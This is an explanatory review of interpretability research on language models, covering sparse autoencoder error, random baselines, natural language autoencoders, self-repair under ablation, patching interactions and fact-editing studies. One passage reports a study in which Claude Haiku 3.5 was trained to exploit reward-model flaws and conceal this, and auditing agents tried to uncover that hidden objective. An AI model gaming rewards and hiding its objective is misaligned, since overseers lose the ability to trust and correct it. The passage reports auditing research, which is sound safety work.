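Two reconstructions can explain the same share of the variance and still change a model's predictions by very different amounts. An experiment on GPT-2 small in early 2024 compared each SAE reconstruction with a random point equally far from the original activation. Inserting the reconstruction into the residual stream caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence in the next-token probabilities as inserting the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The residual-stream errors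 became known as "pathological" because they seemed to fall in directions that especially disrupt the model's predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the random points were a poor baseline, because the model responds less to completely random directions than to those in which real activations vary. They tried two better-matched directions: the difference between two real activations from other text, and the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Errors in these directions generally changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and they do not explain why.

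The SAE's errors look less strange after the correction, but they are no less harmful. They behave roughly like a mixture of real features, so an SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained can damage predictions several times as much as an equal amount of random noise would.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs generally have larger reconstruction errors but change the predictions less, so ranking SAEs by variance explained would put them in the wrong order if the goal is to preserve the model's output.

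Reconstruction errors can also contaminate experiments on single features. Suppose a researcher passes the chatbot's activations through an SAE, sets the flattery feature to zero and puts the reconstruction back into the model. A change in flattery could then come from the missing feature or from everything else the SAE failed to copy. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a remedy, which is to add the reconstruction error back:

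h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where h is the original activation, z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit, and D is the matrix that turns features back into activations. Only the edited feature now changes. The result may still be an unusual activation, so the experiment needs a null baseline as well.

### What the unexplained part contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used 329 SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they calculated the error x − x̂, where x is the original activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and tested how well a linear function of x could predict it.

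If an SAE consistently misses certain directions, a linear function can predict much of its error. Such functions predicted about half of the error on average, ranging from 15 to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was more predictable, at 70 to 95%. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so SAEs of every size can reconstruct some kinds of text poorly even when their average score is good.

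The linearly predictable part of an SAE's error shrinks as SAEs get larger, which suggests that it includes features that a larger SAE would learn. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems to be different. For a fixed number of active features, its share of the total variance stayed about the same across a wide range of SAE sizes in the middle layers and fell slightly in other layers. When the researchers trained a separate SAE on each part of one SAE's error, 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part remained unexplained. The features learned from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable.

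The model uses information in the nonlinear part of the error, so that part is more than noise. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the lost performance returned. Both parts restored performance roughly in proportion to their size.

They also tried a slower but more accurate way of choosing which features should be active. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network could predict up to about 10% of the total error. The researchers suspect that larger SAEs will never remove the nonlinear part. They are extrapolating from existing SAEs, but this is still a reason to doubt that an SAE explaining 90% of the variance is nine tenths of the way to a full description.

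### Scores for random features and random networks

High variance explained doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

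In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The best one recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many combinations of wrong features come close to a given activation. When all features were equally common, the best SAE found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible in that case. The features in this test were independent, unlike those in real models. Korznikov and colleagues think a more realistic test would only be harder, which is plausible, though they tested this claim less thoroughly than the main result.

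They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, but kept part of each SAE random. The decoder holds the feature directions, and the encoder determines which text activates each feature. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts alone. The two scores in the table come from different types of SAE.

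| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay near their random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | What activates each feature | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their random baselines match trained SAEs is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Each of its directions only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that start. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE has plenty of room to learn.

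The strictly frozen versions are a better null baseline, and trained SAEs clearly beat them on both scores in the table. But random directions still explained 58% of the variance, which makes the trained SAE's 85% look less impressive. On a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a person's profession, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at one setting, with both scoring 0.70 where guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any concept by chance.

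In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as SAEs did on the trained models, and a language model's explanations of their features scored about as well. The similarity was greatest in the larger models.

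In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features that represent abstract concepts should. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. Text is already sparse, because any given word is usually absent, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Heap and colleagues argue that the usual average scores can fail to show what SAEs have learned from trained models, not that the SAEs learn nothing.

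Tests that use labeled concepts are often better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, compared SAEs on the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained version scored higher on most of these tests, but those on the random version scored higher on a test of whether removing features affects one concept without affecting others.

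Variance explained can also reach its final level long before an SAE's features settle. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares SAE features learned from different random starting points. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data. By then, the features from different SAEs matched no better than random sets of directions would. The match kept improving for more than 1,000 passes.

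*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) relates reconstruction to behavior more directly. It compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and measures how well the effects of changing single features predict the effect of changing several together. Across three tasks, the correlation between unexplained variance and errors in the predicted direction of the joint effect was between −0.11 and −0.01, so better reconstruction was almost no help in predicting what the features would do.

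### Turning activations into text

A newer method replaces the list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

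1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads that text and outputs a vector.
3. Training compares the vector with the original activation. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favor descriptions that lead to small errors.

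The score is variance explained, calculated with the same formula as for an SAE. The researchers first scale all activations to the same length, so only their direction affects the score.

Before this training, the researchers teach both models using summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude reads a text and guesses which of its features a language model would use to predict the next word. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

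The score does not reward true statements, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which words lose their normal meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. During training, the descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

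The descriptions can also be causally linked to behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description at the end of the previous line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

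The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model just read, and training didn't make them less common. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens. Anthropic has used these descriptions in safety assessments of its models.

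*how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests the score more directly. Its authors trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B, and for one of them they told Claude to write false statements in the initial summaries. After full training, that NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, but a Claude judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. In the normal NLA, the main training raised variance explained from 61% to 70%, while the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

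Most of the score may come from a few true details. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started from summaries of only the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. As in the two-number example, these details may be of little interest, since a researcher already knows what the last word was.

The study used one fairly small model and only 20,000 documents, and its normal NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible. Anthropic's NLA nevertheless explained only 61% of the variance, compared with 70% for the study's. The two scores come from different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no support for using variance explained to judge whether a description is true.

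### Judging features by how useful they are

Some researchers prefer to test whether features help with a task more than a simpler method given the same information. For instance, an SAE feature that detects harmful requests should be compared with a probe trained directly on the activations. If the probe performs better, the feature may still be real, but the SAE has not improved detection.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same calculation using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers and had different layers to choose from, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

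In text classification, SAE features did well against probes that used only the last token's activations, but their advantage shrank when another group of researchers added probes that combined information from all the tokens. How well SAE features seem to perform can therefore depend on how good the baseline is. SAEs also have practical uses outside the model they describe. One system improves search across languages by using SAEs to remove information about which language a text is in from its embedding (a vector that search engines compare).

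Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a task closer to safety. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the model's odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, but none for the idea that connected them.

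However, an agent that could search only the early training data, which included a made-up paper describing the flaws, did well without an NLA. An NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found, and the output of one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. In an earlier study, SAEs did help when their training data included the documents about the flaws, so a negative result for SAEs may reflect their training data more than the method.

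Researchers who want a complete account of how a model computes its outputs argue that usefulness is the wrong standard. Engels and colleagues describe the ambitious goal of the field as understanding networks "from the bottom up", by identifying their variables and the programs that operate on them. A probe needs labeled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, whereas a good set of features might reveal one that nobody expected. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this as a reason to use SAEs for exploration. They also point out that success on a task doesn't establish how the unmodified model works.

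This is a fair objection to relying on task tests alone, but variance explained is still a poor measure of progress towards a complete account. A complete account would have to include the hard feature in the small network, which accounted for 5% of the variance but determined half of the network's answers. It would also have to cover the nonlinear error, which affects predictions and which larger SAEs don't seem to reduce.

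NLAs helped agents find a hidden objective, but the verbalizer is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An investigator can accept this risk if there is another way to check each lead. Showing that a model has no hidden objective also requires knowing what the descriptions leave out.

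## When does a small measured effect hide a large role?

If two attention heads can each produce a model's answer alone, removing one has no effect on the answer unless the other is removed too. The one-point drop in flattery could similarly understate the flattery feature's role if other parts of the model compensate for its removal.

### Three arrangements with small ablation effects

In the table, heads A and B both add to the logit of the right answer, and the last four columns show the resulting total.

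| Arrangement | A adds | B adds | Normal total | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Counterweight | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Saturation means that the total has reached a ceiling, here 4, so the second head makes no difference. A backup head adds nothing while A is working and 4 when A is missing. Both are forms of redundancy, where more than one component can do the same job. A counterweight, B, subtracts three quarters of whatever A adds. Removing A therefore also removes B's −3, and the total falls by only 1.

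Saturation and backup give the same results under every ablation, so a researcher has to tell them apart by looking at what each head adds in normal use. This is the head's direct effect, its contribution to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher ablates the head and lets later layers respond. Researchers call the difference between the two self-repair when the total effect is smaller because later components have changed what they add. The term covers both backups and counterweights.

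### The first measurements of self-repair

Researchers first observed self-repair in the name-completion task, also called indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition heads turn attention away from it, and three Name Mover heads copy the other name to the output.

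When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had not been copying the name to the output began to do so. The researchers labeled eight of them Backup Name Movers, although only four closely resembled the originals.

Backups also expose a weakness of faithfulness scores. If two identical circuits run in parallel and either is enough, one alone reproduces the model's behavior perfectly, so a researcher could miss half of the mechanism. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed random heads or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

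They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Later MLP blocks, which often worked against the model's preferred answer, did so less after the ablation. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

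McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect. Its direct effect can also understate its importance. In their experiments, early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects because later layers depend on what the early ones compute.

Both of these studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in the later layers showed this effect on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

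Part of the effect turned out to be a side effect of normalization. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If the right token's logit is 15 and the scaling rises by 2%, the change in the logit is

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

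so a head that added 0.5 seems to be worth about 0.2, although no other component has done anything different. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that normally oppose the head and relax when it is gone, with different neurons responding on different prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

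They aren't very worried that this will interfere with finding circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing a good part of their measured effect. The risk of missing a component is greater for borderline ones, and for narrow tasks where the repair is complete.

### Was the opposition there all along?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) offers a different account of these observations. Earlier researchers deleted a component and then looked for others that changed. A deletion gives only one measurement, so it can't show whether another component switched on in response or had been reacting in proportion all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied the component's signal gradually.

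In their main task, models judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the core to different values, controlled by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement is true.

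Ordinary ablations fall at arbitrary points on this scale. If a core neuron has the value 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 5, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.67. That pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. The same zero ablation would give a different dose for another pair of statements, which may explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

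Within the normal range, a later component's contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core in the unmodified model. The ablation only removes that opposition. When the dose goes below zero, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a component that opposes it pushes towards the right one.

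Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were "relays", which reinforce the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

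Unlike Rushing and Nanda, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. They also disagree about normalization, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The disagreement about normalization may be smaller than it looks, because their intervention replaces the core's signal with the opposite one, which need not shrink the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda instead removed signals and measured the result on ordinary text.

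The broader conclusion goes further than the evidence. It rests mainly on one task and one position in the text. The researchers also chose candidates whose weights favor or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. The law stops holding beyond λ = −1, where the response levels off, and three of the ten name-completion heads did not follow it. The experiments do show that much apparent compensation can come from components that were active before the intervention.

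If a backup takes over when A is ablated, the measured effect can be zero even though A makes the whole contribution in normal use. With a counterweight, A adds 4 but the model always loses 3 of it, so an ablation effect of 1 is a fair measure of A's net contribution to the current model. It would be misleading only if someone planned to change the counterweight too.

### Why one patch measures two things

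Suppose a researcher runs a model on a normal prompt but replaces one attention head's output with its output from a corrupted prompt. The resulting change in the model's output is called the natural indirect effect. It includes the head's interactions with the rest of the model, although researchers often read it as only the part of the difference between the prompts that passes through that head.

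Let M be 1 if the head has its normal output and 0 if it has its corrupted output. Let R be the same for the prompt that the rest of the model runs on. There are four possible runs, and the results always fit the formula

Y = k + pM + rR + cMR

The natural indirect effect compares the fully normal run with the run in which only the head is corrupted. It is (k + p + r + c) − (k + r), or p + c. Patching in the other direction restores the head in a corrupted run, which gives (k + p) − k, or p. This second quantity is the pure indirect effect, the head's own effect. The difference between them, c, is the interaction, and a researcher can calculate it from the four runs:

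c = Y(both normal) − Y(only the head corrupted) − Y(only the rest corrupted) + Y(both corrupted)

If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, the result is 4 when one or both are active and 0 when neither is. One head's own effect is 4, its interaction is −4 and its natural indirect effect is 0. If the answer needs both heads, the result is 4 when both are active and 0 otherwise, so the own effect is 0, the interaction is 4 and the natural indirect effect is 4.

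Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured these quantities for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name-completion prompts. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. One Name Mover had the largest own effect of any head, +2.575, but its interaction of −2.281 reduced its natural indirect effect to +0.294, which ranked twelfth. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers ranked between 4th and 12th by own effect but between 15th and 128th by natural indirect effect.

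Ranking heads by their own effect causes different mistakes. Nine heads that help find the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by natural indirect effect, but only one ranked that high by its own effect. No name is repeated in a corrupted prompt, so restoring one of these heads has almost no effect. The results do not show that either ranking is correct.

The interaction is small if the two prompts put the model in nearly the same state, and zero if the later layers simply add up the effects of the head and the rest. On a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. For name completion with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping the two names instead of using unrelated ones raised the correlation in GPT-2 small to 0.919, but it also pushed four of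 the heads that detect repetition out of the top 26. Closely matched prompts therefore reduce interactions partly because they leave some of the mechanism untested.

Groups of heads can interact so that ablating more of them has a smaller effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

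A head's interaction value also doesn't show which components the head interacts with. Ablating the Name Movers barely changed the effects of three of the four backup heads that most resemble them, even though a negative interaction looks like a sign of a backup. Another head, with an interaction of only −0.07, behaved much more like a backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 after the ablation.

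Finding such relationships requires ablating components together, which soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs. For the flattery feature, a researcher could start by ablating it with each of the few features most similar to it. If two features each lower the flattery rate by 1 point alone but by 12 points together, the extra 10 points come from their interaction. The researcher would also need to ablate matched pairs of random directions, since disturbances can reinforce one another, as they did in MambaVision.

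### What patching one place at a time leaves out

Suppose head A feeds head B, which copies A's output. Call their outputs a and b, both 0 on the normal prompt. If a researcher sets a to 1, b also becomes 1. If the researcher instead sets b to 1, a stays at 0 because A comes earlier. Therefore, no single patch produces a = 1 with b = 0.

Now compare two explanations of the output:

Y = a + b

Y = a + b + 5a(b − a)

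When a researcher patches only one head, the model computes the other head's value, so some combinations of a and b never occur. The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, so the two explanations agree on every patch of a single head. If the researcher patches both heads at once and sets a to 1 and b to 0, the first explanation predicts 1 and the second predicts −4.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) works out which interactions stay hidden in this way when explanations are polynomials of degree three or less. If the connections between components are linear, single patches reveal nothing about 30% of the dimensions of the space of these polynomials with two components, and 71.4% with five. Nonlinear connections hide less, and some kinds hide no polynomials.

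Real connections are not perfectly straight. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, none of these polynomials was completely hidden from single patches. However, in 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection to be hardest to see was more than ten times as visible with joint patching as with single patches, measured by its mean square. This shows how easily a researcher could detect such an interaction if it existed, but not whether it exists.

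To find out, Kadu and colleagues measured one directly, using the connection from S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers in the name-completion circuit. They measured a Name Mover's effect on the output with an S-Inhibition head in its normal state, then changed that head and measured the effect again. This requires the same kind of four-run comparison as the interaction c.

In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change within each run had a median of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also found small changes in all eight sentence types. One criterion was a change below 1% of the Name Mover's full range. That range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the limit was looser than it sounds, at roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

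The researchers call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads failed. Most of the changes for those heads were too small to distinguish from rounding errors. The experiment also held the Name Mover's output fixed, so it tested only how the model combines the two heads' outputs. S-Inhibition heads are supposed to work mainly by changing which name the Name Movers copy, and the test excluded that effect.

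The result is therefore compatible with the interaction of −2.281 that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found for one Name Mover. They measured its interaction with everything else that differs between two prompts, while Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head and held the Name Mover's output fixed. Ignoring hidden interactions can cause large errors in principle, but the error was usually small on this connection.

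A researcher couldn't have learned this from single patches. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict the interaction. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction. Measuring the interaction directly takes only two extra runs of the AI model for each combination tested.

### When a large effect overstates a role

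Patching can also make a component look more important than it is, by sending a signal through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input, so the output normally depends only on the third. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and patches in a signal from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The sum of those units has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

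The patch took a difference in the first unit that the network ignores and converted it into a change in a normally inactive unit, so it only seems to show that this direction carries the input. The paper concedes that the distinction between the misleading direction and the working one is somewhat artificial in such a small network, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer would turn the first into the second. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

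The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The researchers searched one MLP block for the direction that most changed the model's preference between the two names. Patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire block increased it by 8%. A part with a much larger effect than the whole is a warning sign, though it could also mean that two pathways the model normally uses cancel each other out. The researchers think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that such directions exist in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate.

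Removing the part of the direction that does not affect the rest of the model reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Such a part is easy to find by accident, since at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the block have no influence on its output. For comparison, a direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, reversing the model's average preference. Its effect was still 127.5% after a similar correction, and other tests supported its role in the circuit.

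This mistake matters less to a researcher who only wants to control the model, but one who wants to monitor it would be watching a direction that plays no part in its normal answers.

### Stating the assumptions

Backup heads and dormant pathways both violate assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behavior of interest. They want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and on what basis. They want the main text to list the assumptions, explain how to test each one or what evidence would count against it, and say how the conclusions would change if it failed.

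Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A good faithfulness score or a large patching effect shows that an explanation fits the measurements, but a claim about the cause also depends on assumptions. For the flattery feature, the researcher could disclose that the one-point drop measures the feature's role only if no other feature compensates for its loss, and that they tested this assumption by ablating the ten most similar features along with it.

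Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of 30 papers that found no section devoted to such assumptions. But the checkers saw only the abstracts and basic details such as title and year, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. A smaller audit of ten papers covered the main text and also found no dedicated section, but it counted six as partly discussing their assumptions.

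Researchers may have tested an assumption even if their paper has no section on it. One of Lin and Liu's main examples is the name-completion circuit. They criticize Wang and colleagues, who discovered it, for not stating the assumption that it covers every pathway. But Wang and colleagues had tested this assumption under the name "completeness", found backup heads, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

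## Which claims were built on small effects, and what did later tests find?

Several well-known claims about language models began with a measured effect that other researchers later tested on a different outcome. The original measurements mostly held up, and some of the effects were not small. But the effect on the outcome people cared about was often small, so the original measurement supported a narrower claim than the one it became known for.

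### Neurons that store facts

A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must hold that fact somewhere. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of neurons in the MLP blocks express each fact, and called them knowledge neurons. They searched BERT, which has about 37,000 neurons of this kind. For each one, they raised the activation w in small steps from zero to its normal value w̄ and added up how strongly P, the probability of the right answer, responded:

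score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

The researchers kept the neurons that scored well across many wordings of the same fact. They adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, so the final average of 4.13 is not itself a discovery.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to a similar number of neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2%, so the effect depended on which neurons were changed. But these are relative changes. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60, a 29% drop leaves it at 0.43, and the model will often still answer "Dublin".

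In a more demanding test in the same paper, Dai and colleagues edited the weights attached to about four neurons per fact to replace the old answer with a new one. The model's answer changed 48.5% of the time, and it became the intended new answer 34.4% of the time. Editing random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. The researchers called their experiments a proof of concept and noted that they had not studied how the neurons interact.

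Later work made the broader claim that MLP weights store knowledge and that editing them controls what a model states as fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by running the same search on grammar, where right and wrong answers are easy to define ("those horses", not "that horses"). In BERT, they found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of plural words, including words such as "several" that were not used in the search.

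The intervention hardly changed which words BERT chose. The model chose the right word in every test sentence before the intervention and in 94.8% of them afterwards. In three similar tests, the drop was 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For factual edits, Niu and colleagues cite another group's evaluation, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The original success rate of 34.4% falls within that range, so readers could have seen this limit from the start.

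Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. As evidence, they note that the plural neuron also affects "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't have to ("scattered rioting" is correct). Whether such patterns count as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. The neurons contribute far more to particular facts than other active neurons do, but the experiments don't show that a fact is confined to them or that they determine the answer by themselves.

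### Where a model holds a fact and where to change it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where the model stores facts. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that it usually got the answer wrong. In this corrupted run, they restored one activation at a time to its normal value and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

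The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points, nearly half the loss, so the claim was not built on a small effect. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6.

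Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. They then built an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one such block so that the subject calls up a different fact. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. This seemed to confirm the location, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 99.6% on the same measure. An edit can therefore succeed without showing where the fact was. (Meng and colleagues found that ROME was better at carrying the change over to paraphrases while leaving other facts alone.)

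If tracing shows where a fact is, editing that fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by editing 652 facts that the model GPT-J stated correctly, each at several layers. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

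The 0.1-point gain may make tracing look worse than it is. Average editing success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the others. That left very little variation for tracing to explain.

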